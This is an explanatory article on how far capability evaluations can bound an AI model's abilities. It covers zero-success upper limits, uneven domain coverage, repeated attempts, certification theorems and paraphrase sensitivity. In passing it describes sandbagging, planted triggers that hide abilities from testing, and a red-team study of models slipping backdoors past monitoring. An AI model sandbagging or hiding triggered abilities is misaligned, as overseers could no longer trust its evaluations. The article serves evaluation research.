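# Bounding AI capability from evaluations with limited and uneven coverage

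## What a capability evaluation samples and what a low score shows

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding faults in software or planning a laboratory procedure, counts the successes, and draws a conclusion about tasks outside that set. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. Much of the interest is in dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks and helping to make weapons.

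An evaluation's conclusion can be a lower bound, meaning a level of performance the model has reached, or an upper bound, meaning a value its true performance does not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Release decisions rely on upper bounds. A developer who releases a model without special safeguards because it failed every network intrusion test is claiming that it will also fail for a great many users, on tasks and wordings that no tester tried. The number of possible tasks is practically unlimited, while the evaluation may sample only a few hundred, unevenly spread. Whether that sample can support an upper bound across all possible tasks depends on how the evaluator drew it and which upper bound is needed for the decision.

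### From a risk to a number

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a process that produces an upper bound on a given model's score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The post divides this process into four steps and illustrates them with a study of models that write code for a company and may try to plant backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker in later.

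The evaluator first chooses a risk metric, the quantity the decision depends on. In the coding study, it was proportional to the number of backdoors a model inserts during a deployment. Nobody can count those in advance, so the evaluator builds a proxy task, a testable substitute for the dangerous or impractical one. The researchers wrote software problems in which a model tried to slip a backdoor past monitoring. The evaluator then uses prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance the model can give, a step called elicitation. In the study, a red team playing the attacker prompted the models to carry out the most promising attacks. Finally, the evaluator extrapolates from the proxy results to real use. The researchers used statistics and game theory to estimate, erring on the high side, how many backdoors the models might insert.

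A large sample makes the measurement on the proxy more precise. It does not correct for a proxy that leaves out an important part of the real task, or for weak elicitation, which can lower every score in the sample at once.

### What the evaluator samples

The score on the proxy comes from a sample with several nested levels. The evaluator chooses domains, which are groups of tasks that call on similar skills, such as software or biology. The evaluator then chooses tasks within each domain, a phrasing for each task, and one or more attempts at each phrasing. The number of attempts matters because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may solve a task on one run but fail it on the next. A score of 0 out of 300 might come from 300 tasks in a few domains, each phrased one way and attempted once.

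Statistical formulas treat the choice of test questions as random. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions are drawn from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, so that the score on the sample estimates an underlying skill. This assumption is convenient but often false, because evaluators write the tasks that they have the resources to write and know how to grade. Domains that are easy to grade automatically, such as programming, tend to be covered first.

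An evaluation samples prompt wordings and graders as well as test items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated a test with one prompt wording, one grading model and one randomness setting, and computed the usual 95% interval from the variation across test items alone. The interval should have contained the true value in 95% of runs, but it did so in 42% with the fewest items and 7% with the most, because adding items narrows the interval without reducing the error from the fixed wording and grader. The same mechanism applies to capability tests, but the percentages do not, because Messing rescaled the sizes of these errors from a study of ideology scoring.

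### Why a success weighs more than a failure

One success, at any attempt and in any phrasing, shows that the model can do the task, unless the grader erred or the model had seen the answer. A failure shows much less, because the model may have failed despite having the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). It takes from the philosophical literature the idea that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that definition, a single success shows only that the success rate is above zero, and showing reliability takes repeated successes.

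A competent model can fail an evaluation for many reasons. Redwood Research lists an aversion to harmful tasks that persists after training for helpfulness, a habit of imitating what a human would write instead of working out the best answer, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The best strategy for a model may also be one that no human would think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds more ordinary obstacles, such as refusals, broken infrastructure and CAPTCHAs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that whether a system solves a problem depends in practice on the skill of the person asking, which makes it especially hard to show that a system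 lacks a capability.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* concludes that large samples matter only for measuring average performance, and that a few closely watched runs, with a person clearing obstacles, are better for finding the "upper bound" of what an agent can achieve. But the best run observed is only a lower bound on the best run possible, and some evaluators hold that testing can never establish more than a lower bound.

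Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of testing as the estimation of a lower bound. They place all dangers on one scale of severity. The estimate is the highest severity at which any test has found the AI system capable. Tests above the system's true level always fail, and no test gives a false alarm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity r, the rate at which testers detect an ability at a given severity when the system has it. If R is the sensitivity added up (integrated) over the range from some level ŷ to the true level, then

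Probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower = exp(−R).

Their illustration uses a capability scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5. If the tests' sensitivity is low but even across the scale, testers have a chance of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing, even once the system has reached level 10. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody could write harder tests, that chance rises to 0.4. (A baseline sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces both figures: exp(−0.5 × 5) is 0.08, and exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) is 0.41.) Moving the threshold up into the thinly tested range raises the chance above 0.8, however good the tests are at lower levels.

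Bova and colleagues leave the question of what systems cannot do to future work, but their formula gives an upper limit on a system's true danger level if the tests' sensitivity above the estimate is known. Suppose the highest level that testers detected is ŷ, and R is the sensitivity accumulated between ŷ and the true level. The probability of an estimate as low as ŷ is then exp(−R), which falls below 0.05 when R passes 3. The 95% limit is therefore the level at which the sensitivity accumulated above ŷ reaches 3. With a constant sensitivity of 2 per level, this limit is one and a half levels above ŷ, but with a sensitivity of 0.1 it is thirty levels above, which is beyond the top of the ten-level scale. Failed tests lower the limit only to the extent that they would have detected danger in a more capable system, and Bova and colleagues concede that this sensitivity is difficult to judge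 in such a young field.

### Which quantity the bound limits

A single scale of danger also hides the differences between domains and the evaluator's choice of which quantity to bound, which has to come before any computation. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations need a theory of capability and that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. An upper bound could apply to at least three different quantities.

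The average success rate over the mix of tasks a model will be given in use suits questions such as how much of an office's work the model could take over. When ability in one domain is dangerous by itself, the decision depends on the success rate in the worst domain, where the model most often succeeds at what it should not be able to do. For an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, the deciding quantity is the chance of at least one success in many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

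An average success rate can also hide how successes are spread across tasks. A rate of 1% may mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task once in a hundred tries. Retrying a failed task helps only in the second case, where a user will nearly always succeed after enough tries.

### The limit after no successes

Suppose a model fails all of n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance of success p. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper limit, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only one time in twenty:

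(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n failures in n trials is p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred failures give a limit of 1.0%. The 95% means that a model whose true rate was above the limit would fail all n trials less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that would require a prior view of how capable the model was likely to be.

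The limit on the average success rate can be tight even when the chance of at least one success over many attempts could still be high. After n failures and no successes, the data are still consistent with a chance as high as 95% of at least one success in the next n attempts. To show that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 58,000 independent failures.

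The formula also requires that the trials be drawn at random from the tasks the limit applies to. Suppose they are not, and an evaluator runs 300 tasks in six domains and the model fails every one.

| Domain | Failed tasks | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 200 | 1.5% |
| Computer use | 60 | 4.9% |
| Data analysis | 25 | 11.3% |
| Network intrusion | 10 | 25.9% |
| Biology | 5 | 45.1% |
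| Persuasion | 0 | none |
| All six pooled | 300 | 1.0% |

The pooled figure is correct for a deployment with the same mix as the test, where two thirds of the requests concern software and none concern persuasion. We can infer very little from it about any other deployment. A model that always succeeds at persuasion and fails at everything else would be certain to produce these 300 failures. A model that succeeds at 30% of biology tasks would fail all five biology tasks in the test about one time in six, yet if half of the requests in use concerned biology, its overall success rate would be at least 15%.

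Suppose instead that users spread their requests evenly over the six domains. The highest average success rate consistent with the 300 failures, at the 95% level, is then about 24%. A model would reach it by always succeeding at persuasion, which was not tested, succeeding at 45.1% of biology tasks and failing at everything else. If the deployment also excluded persuasion, the figure would fall to 9%, still nine times the pooled limit. The limit for the worst of the five tested domains is 45.1%, set by biology, which had the fewest tasks, and the 200 software tasks do not lower it. To get a limit of 1% in every domain from the data alone, the evaluator would need about 300 failed tasks in each, or 1,800 in all. Reaching that limit with fewer tasks would require an argument that failure in one domain is evidence about another.

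### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Repeating a task gives less evidence than running a new one, because some tasks are beyond a model and one failure makes another on the same task more likely. If a model fails all eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, the formula for 800 independent trials gives an upper limit of 0.4% on its success rate, which is too low because the attempts aren't independent. Miller warns that pooling repeated answers to one question violates the assumption of independent draws. Questions that share a passage of text or are translations of one another violate it too. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average, was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

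Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. The uncertainty in an average score has one part that comes from differences between tasks and another that comes from the model's inconsistency on a single task. More attempts per task shrink only the second part; more tasks shrink both. Let ρ, the within-task correlation, be the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. Then T attempts at each of m tasks are worth

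mT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Survey statisticians know the divisor as Kish's design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, brings it into model evaluation. At a correlation of 0.7, the 800 attempts are worth 800 / (1 + 7 × 0.7), or about 136 trials. No number of further repeats would raise the figure above 143, which is 100 divided by 0.7, whereas 800 different tasks would have been worth the full 800.

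A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, and from about 0.5 to 0.7 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. The 0.30 came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it solved only 6.6%. At that value, 800 attempts would give as much information as about 258 independent trials. Repeats may therefore add more information where success is rare, but one result is weak evidence for a general rule.

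If every attempt fails, the results have no variance from which to estimate the correlation, so the evaluator has to borrow an estimate from another test. The design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, so applying it to the zero-success formula is an approximation. With 136 trials, this gives an upper limit of 2.2%. A more cautious method is to count each task once and ignore repeated attempts, which gives a limit of 3.0% for 100 tasks and holds whatever the correlation.

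### The two gaps

Even a well-counted sample covers only the tasks that evaluators ran. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model for extending those results to tasks that nobody ran. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance over the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different choice of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test. The sample in the invented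 example contains nothing similar to the persuasion tasks, so a limit on capability at those tasks has to come from an assumption about how domains relate.

The other gap is between performance in the test and performance in use, and it would remain even if the evaluator ran every possible task. Users may have better prompts, more attempts and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated tries. The model may also behave differently on inputs that do not look like a test. Redwood Research proposes replacing the users, and if necessary the model, with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists and is probably more skilled. This comparison holds while the deployment stays fixed, but the developer has to repeat the evaluation as scaffolding and training methods improve.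 That is possible as long as the model remains secure on the developer's servers. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download and modify, the stand-in would have to match the entire machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could produce one.

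## When finite tests can certify performance across domains

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, investigated which relations between domains let an evaluator draw conclusions about one domain from tests in another. They proved how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate a model's performance in every domain at once, and showed that for some capabilities no feasible number of tests is enough.

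### Capability as a summary of graded answers

In Wu and colleagues' framework, a task consists of a distribution over items, such as questions or prompts, and a judge that grades the model's answer to each item. The evaluator sees only the grades. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the grades are distributed across a family of tasks. Examples include the list of a model's average error rates in every domain, which they call the risk profile, and the highest error rate in that list.

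An evaluation achieves accuracy ε with failure probability δ if, for every possible model, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a risk profile, the estimates for all domains must be within ε of their true values simultaneously. If ε and δ are both 0.05, all the reported rates must be within five percentage points of their true values in at least 95% of evaluations. The theorems hold for any grade between 0 and 1, so they apply to success rates as well as error rates.

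Because the guarantee must hold for every model, the evaluator cannot assume that a model that is poor at programming is also poor at biology. The definition of capability covers only what the model does when asked. Sandbagging therefore lowers capability as defined, and a valid certificate would not cover what the model could do with better elicitation. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows the entire task family, including how likely each item is in each domain. Nobody knows this about future users' requests, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of partial knowledge to later work.

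### Unrelated domains

Wu and colleagues prove that when m domains have nothing in common, any evaluation needs at least a constant times m/ε² tests in the worst case to estimate a model's error rate in each domain to within ε. In their proof, each domain consists of a single question, and a separate coin flip for each domain sets the model's error rate at ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. An estimate within ε of the true rate reveals how the coin fell. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, and tries in one domain give no information about the coin in another. An evaluator with too few tests therefore has to test at least one domain too little, even if they choose each test based on all the earlier answers.

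Testing every domain separately comes close to this minimum. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent grades can differ from its expected value, implies that ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) tests per domain are enough. For six domains with ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 1,100 tests per domain, or 6,600 in all.

An evaluator who wants to know only the performance in the worst domain saves no tests. Wu and colleagues use the same coin flips to argue for this, but the coin flips do not quite show it, because about half the domains would then share the highest rate and an evaluator could safely guess it. The argument works if the model instead has the lower rate in every domain except possibly one, where it has the higher rate. The evaluator does not know which domain that might be and has to test all m closely enough to find it.

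The factor 1/ε² comes from success rates near one half, where results vary most. When a model fails every trial, fewer trials are needed, about 3/ε to bound its success rate at ε. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats the absence of a capability as this kind of one-sided test on a single success rate.

The success rate on any mix of the tested domains is a weighted average of the domain rates, so a full profile of those rates also covers every such mix. The evaluator therefore does not need to guess how often users will turn to each domain, provided that users stay within these domains and their requests in each one resemble the test items.

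### One sample for overlapping domains

Evaluators may need fewer tests when domains share items. For example, the domains might be groups of users who all draw their requests from one pool, in different proportions. The model's answer to a request is then evidence about its performance for every group that might make that request, if the evaluator weights the result correctly.

Let p_i(z) be the probability of item z in domain i. The evaluator chooses a single sampling distribution q, which must give some probability to every item that can occur in any domain. The evaluator draws n items from q and grades the model's answers. To estimate performance in domain i, the evaluator multiplies each grade by the weight

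w_i(z) = p_i(z)/q(z)

and averages the results. An item twice as common in the domain as in the sample counts double, and an item that never occurs in the domain counts for nothing. This method is importance weighting. The weights cancel the difference between the sample and the domain, so the average is right in expectation for all m domains, and one set of tests serves them all.

The price is a larger variance, because a rare item with a large weight can swing the average. Since grades lie between 0 and 1, the variance is at most the second moment of the weights, which is their average square under q:

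E_q[w_i²] = 1 + χ²(p_i‖q), where χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

The chi-squared divergence χ² is zero when the domain and the sample have the same mix, and it grows as they differ. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, explain the practical meaning: n weighted draws are worth roughly n/(1 + χ²) draws from the domain itself. A good q therefore stays close to every domain at once. The chi-squared radius V measures how well the best choice of q can do for the domain it serves worst:

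V = min over q of [ max over i of χ²(p_i‖q) ].

Wu and colleagues combine importance weighting with a method called median-of-means, which protects the estimate from a few huge weights. The evaluator splits the n weighted grades into blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity of known variance strays far from its mean, a block of 8(1 + V)/ε² tests misses the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median can miss only if at least half the blocks miss, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows. A number of blocks proportional to log(2m/δ) brings it down to δ/m for each domain, or δ for all m together. Multiplying the number of blocks by their size gives the total cost:

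n on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε².

The constants in a survey by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, show when median-of-means can guarantee accuracy with fewer tests than a plain average. With variance σ² and failure probability δ′ for each domain, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that a plain average is accurate to within ε after (1/δ′) · σ²/ε² tests, while the guarantee for median-of-means requires 32 ln(1/δ′) · σ²/ε². Dividing δ = 0.05 among six domains gives δ′ = 1/120, so the multipliers of σ²/ε² are 120 for the plain average and 153 for median-of-means, which therefore saves no tests. With 1,000 domains, the multipliers are 20,000 and 317, so median-of-means requires far fewer.

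The number of tests saved by sharing a sample also depends on the number of domains. Suppose each group of users draws its requests evenly from its own half of a common pool. If q is uniform over the pool, every weight is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. With weights this small, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the median is unnecessary. About 4,400 shared tests then replace 6,600 separate ones for six groups, and about 8,500 replace 2.1 million for 1,000 groups.

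Wu and colleagues used half-pools of this kind to prove that the log m in the formula is unavoidable. In their construction, the model's error rate is slightly higher on the items in one group's half than on the rest. An accurate profile would identify which of the m groups this is, but each answer gives only a little information about it. They also extended the method to infinitely many domains by testing a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every domain is close to one of them. If a prompt consists of k independent yes-or-no features that all occur at the same unknown rate, the amount of testing needed to cover every possible rate grows roughly as √k.

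### The cost of a 2% share

Suppose domains share no items, and domain i receives a share s of the tests, drawn in the domain's own proportions. Each of its items then has weight 1/s, every other item has weight 0, and the second moment of the weights is s · (1/s)² = 1/s. For a domain with 2% of the tests, the second moment is 50, so the whole suite has to be about 50 times as large as a test devoted to that domain. Weighting adds no evidence here, since a suite of 50,000 tests has 1,000 in the domain, the same number as the dedicated test would need.

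The 300-task test from the earlier example covers its six domains very unevenly. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 740 tasks to estimate the success rate of a single domain to within five points at 95% confidence. If the evaluator enlarges the suite without changing its mix, it has to reach these sizes:

| Domain | Share of tests | Second moment of weights | Suite size for ±5 points in this domain |
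|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 66.7% | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| Computer use | 20.0% | 5 | 3,700 |
| Data analysis | 8.3% | 12 | 8,900 |
| Network intrusion | 3.3% | 30 | 22,100 |
| Biology | 1.7% | 60 | 44,300 |
| Persuasion | 0% | undefined | no size is enough |

Dividing the tests equally among the m domains minimizes the largest second moment. Each domain then has 1/m of the tests and a second moment of m, so V is m − 1, and the number of tests needed is again the same as when each domain is tested separately.

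Partial overlap helps, but the thinly tested part still contributes most of the second moment. If half of a domain's requests are of kinds that make up 2% of the tests, and the other half are of kinds that make up 20%, the second moment is 0.5²/0.02 + 0.5²/0.20 = 12.5 + 1.25 = 13.75.

Domains overlap here only if they share items, not just skills. A biology question and a programming task therefore have no overlap, even if models' scores on them are strongly correlated. The theorem cannot rely on that correlation because it must also hold for models whose scores don't follow it. Untested inputs within a single domain cause the same problem as untested domains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that a test expected to include inputs from a triggering set at most about once cannot reliably estimate risk where those inputs are common.

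### Conditions on the lower bound

The formula with V guarantees that one method works. Wu and colleagues need further conditions to show that other methods cannot do much better. They prove that an evaluator who draws every test independently from a fixed q needs on the order of S/ε² tests, where S is the largest second moment among the domains and is always at least 1 + V. The proof requires δ to be below 3/8 and no weight to exceed cS/ε, where c is a small constant.

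The proof compares two models. On every item, one model's error rate is slightly above one half and the other's is slightly below, by a margin proportional to the item's weight in the worst-covered domain. Their error rates in that domain differ by 2ε, but their graded answers are nearly indistinguishable until n reaches the order of S/ε². The cap on the weights keeps the margins small enough for both rates to be valid probabilities.

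For domains without overlap, the largest weight equals S, so the cap holds whenever ε is at most c (the proof takes c to be no more than 1/8). No method of analysis can then avoid the factor of 50 for a domain with a 2% share, as long as the evaluator keeps those shares. The same lower bound applies to an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers, provided that the average distribution of the chosen tests meets a similar cap. Wu and colleagues calculate that average for a reference model whose grades are coin flips.

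Without the cap, V can overstate how much testing is needed. Suppose a domain matches q except on a small set of items, which has probability 0.005 in the domain but only one in eight million under q. The weight on those items is 40,000 and the second moment is about 200. Yet leaving them out changes the domain's success rate by at most half a percentage point, so an evaluator who needs accuracy to within five points can ignore them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a "truncated" radius might close the gap between their upper and lower bounds, but leave the problem open.

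Other measures of distance give less weight to such rare items. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that in a fairly general setting the necessary and sufficient sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the weights instead of the weights themselves. In the example, this exponential is about 1.05. But an accurate average is of little use in deciding whether to release the model if its only dangerous successes fall in the omitted half a percent of requests.

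### Exceptions to a rule

Some claims allow no exceptions, or only a known number of them. For example, a developer might want to certify that a model adds every pair of numbers correctly or follows a formal specification on every input. Wu and colleagues show that black-box tests, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, cannot support such claims without further assumptions about the model.

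Let each input consist of n bits, so that there are 2^n possible inputs, and let f(x) = 1 mean that the model makes an error on input x. The evaluator may try T inputs and has to report the total number of errors to within M. The only thing the evaluator knows about the model is that a logic circuit of limited size can compute f, and that size need only be proportional to n. The theorem states that if

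T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

no evaluator can achieve this with probability 2/3 for every such model.

To prove it, Wu and colleagues put the inputs in numerical order and flip a coin. On heads, the model makes no errors. On tails, it errs on an interval of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs with a random starting point, and nowhere else. Until the evaluator sees an error, the choice of inputs cannot depend on which case holds, and the chance that any of the T inputs lands in the interval is at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n, or 1/4 under the condition. Suppose, then, that every answer the evaluator sees is correct:

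- If the evaluator reports M errors or fewer, the report is wrong whenever the interval exists and the tests missed it. That happens with probability at least ½ × ¾, or 3/8.
- If the evaluator reports more than M errors, the report is wrong whenever the model makes none, which is half the time.

Both figures exceed the permitted failure rate of one third. The model with the interval is also simple to build, because it only compares its input with two fixed numbers.

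With 40-bit inputs and a tolerance of 1,000 errors, the condition covers any evaluation of up to about 137 million queries. If the model answered that many random queries correctly, the 95% upper limit on its average error rate would be only about two in 100 million. But there are 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so that rate still allows about 24,000 errors.

Wu and colleagues count errors in a model that is supposed to be right. The same proof applies to hidden successes, though they do not use it that way. Let f(x) = 1 mark an input on which a model that seems to lack a skill shows it. Then 137 million failures could not rule out a block of 2,001 successes. A user searching blindly would be as unlikely as the evaluator to find the block. The block becomes dangerous when somebody knows where it is, perhaps because they planted a trigger, or when ordinary use reaches that region more often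 than testing does.

The theorem concerns logic circuits, and Wu and colleagues only say that they expect similar results for neural networks. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove one for an idealised version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They ask how many examples an evaluator needs to prove that a model computes exactly the intended function, if the evaluator can choose the best possible examples. If the model may have one more attention head (a component that selects parts of the input) than the function requires, and six more coordinates in its internal representation, there are up to 2^n faulty models, each wrong on its own separate set of inputs. Each example can expose only one of them, so the proof takes up to 2^n examples. Tolerating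 a fixed percentage of errors makes the number manageable again, but a fixed percentage of 2^n inputs is still a very large number of errors.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 models at each of three lengths. Every model had to pass two checks without error, each using up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. With 10-bit numbers, ten of the 150 still made mistakes on pairs held back from training, typically about five among 3.1 million examples. These errors arose from ordinary training rather than being planted, and no two models failed on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed all ten models. Random sampling would need 3.0 million examples, or 96% of the held-out set, to expose them all with 95% probability.

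### Structure that real models might supply

The same task can become easy with the right knowledge about the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. A parity function picks out some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the evaluator knows that f, which marks the model's errors, is a parity function. Then the model either makes no errors, because f picks out no bits, or errs on exactly half of all inputs. If it does err, the chance that 20 random tests all miss the errors is about one in a million. With 40-bit inputs, the evaluator could identify f exactly in 40 tests, each with a single bit set to 1.

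This works only if the evaluator is certain that f belongs to the class. If f could also be a parity function with one added interval of exceptions, millions of tests would again be too few. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that some functions have short certificates among circuits of a given size, but need exponentially many examples if the circuits are allowed one more gate.

The candidate structures in real models are much looser. One is a small set of abilities shared by many tasks, so that results in one domain would measure abilities that another requires. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 items. From a model's answers to only 16 items, its method could predict the model's scores on 112 held-out tasks with a mean error below 7%. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025)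 also reports a small number of common factors across 60 models and 44 tasks.

A mean error is a weak basis for an upper bound, because the bound has to cover the model that departs furthest from the pattern. The pattern is also drawn from existing models, and may not hold for a new model that is trained differently. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested a related method that combines estimated abilities with the content of each question. The method improved predictions for new questions in a familiar scenario, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to a different scenario, which is what an evaluator faces with an untested domain.

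Training may also make some kinds of hidden exception unlikely, a possibility that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open. Their experiment gives mixed evidence. Among the 10-bit models, 90% of the known errors fell in a third of the held-out examples, those whose sum was either correct or had one of its three highest bits changed. An evaluator who had guessed this could have searched more efficiently. But one of the faulty 12-bit models had no errors in the corresponding subset.

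An evaluator who can look inside the model does not have to rely on tests alone. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer finds the largest of several numbers and used that understanding to prove a minimum accuracy. They repeated the proofs on 151 separately trained copies. A proven minimum accuracy also limits how many wrong answers the model can give, including on untested inputs. A more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter limit. The main obstacle, even in a network this small, was that errors accumulated without any structure a short proof could use.

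## One question asked in many phrasings

A benchmark usually asks each question in a single wording, but users phrase the same question in many ways. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's success depends on the wording. They define the accessibility A_q of a question q as the probability that the model succeeds on a phrasing of q drawn at random from all reasonable phrasings with the same meaning. A model's accessibility profile consists of these probabilities for every question in a benchmark.

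The profile's average, μ, is the chance of success on a random question in a random phrasing. A conventional score estimates roughly this average from one phrasing per question. The score does not show how the successes are spread over the questions.

### Two models that score 60%

Suppose two models each score 60% on a test of 100 questions. The first always answers the same 60 questions correctly and never the other 40, however a user words them. The second answers each of the 100 questions correctly in 60% of phrasings. If a user tries five independent phrasings of each question and counts any success, the first model still scores 60%. The second fails all five phrasings of a question with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%, so it scores about 99%. A model between these extremes might always answer 30 questions correctly, answer 60 correctly in half of their phrasings, and never answer the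 other 10 correctly.

| Model | Average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions always, 40 never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30 always, 60 half the time, 10 never | 60% | 88% | 32% |
| All 100 in 60% of phrasings | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Faghih and colleagues call the last two columns Access@5 and Reliable@5. For k phrasings, the definitions are

Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A_q)^k,

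Reliable@k = average over questions of A_q^k.

An evaluator who saw 60 successes on 100 randomly chosen questions could put a 95% upper limit of about 68% on the average success rate. That limit would be correct for all three models, yet a user of the last one could reach 99% by rephrasing. Such a user's success on each question depends on the best phrasing they can find, so the average can underestimate what they can get from the model.

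Counting a success on any phrasing makes sense only if the user can recognise it. An attacker can run exploit code to see whether it works, but somebody who gets five different answers to a factual question may not know which is right. In an earlier study, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), seven models paraphrased factual questions themselves and then gave one final answer to each. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose only from 39.4% to 41.8%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20.9% to 18.4%.

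### Writing and checking the phrasings

To estimate accessibility, Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each benchmark question several times. They told it to change the structure in some rewrites, such as by reordering clauses or substituting synonyms, and to use a particular tone in others, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. A filter discarded any rewrite that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the rewrite had the same meaning as the original, and a smaller language model checked that the two versions logically implied each other.

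Five human annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs of phrasings and agreed with the automatic decision on 97% to 98% of them. Each question has several paraphrases, so the remaining errors affect a larger share of questions than of paraphrases. On the arithmetic questions, the disagreement rate was 2.3%. If that share of paraphrases were faulty, about 13% of questions with six paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase. These faults would mostly make a model look less reliable than it is, because a paraphrase that changes the question usually changes the answer.

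The study kept questions with at least five valid phrasings, and the typical question had seven to ten. It tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and GPT families. Most are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest, GPT-5.4-Mini, is a reduced version of a larger model. Each model answered every phrasing once, always choosing its most probable next word, and the study estimated A_q as the share of phrasings it answered correctly.

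### Profiles of real models

The six benchmarks test short factual answers (SimpleQA), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and calls to software tools (BFCL). The table gives the median of each quantity over models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy in the original wording | Correct in every phrasing tested | Correct in at least one |
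|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

Failing a question in its original wording was often weak evidence that the model could not answer it. On GSM8K, the median model correctly answered at least one rephrasing of 64% of the questions it had first failed. The figure was 56% on TruthfulQA and 35% on BFCL.

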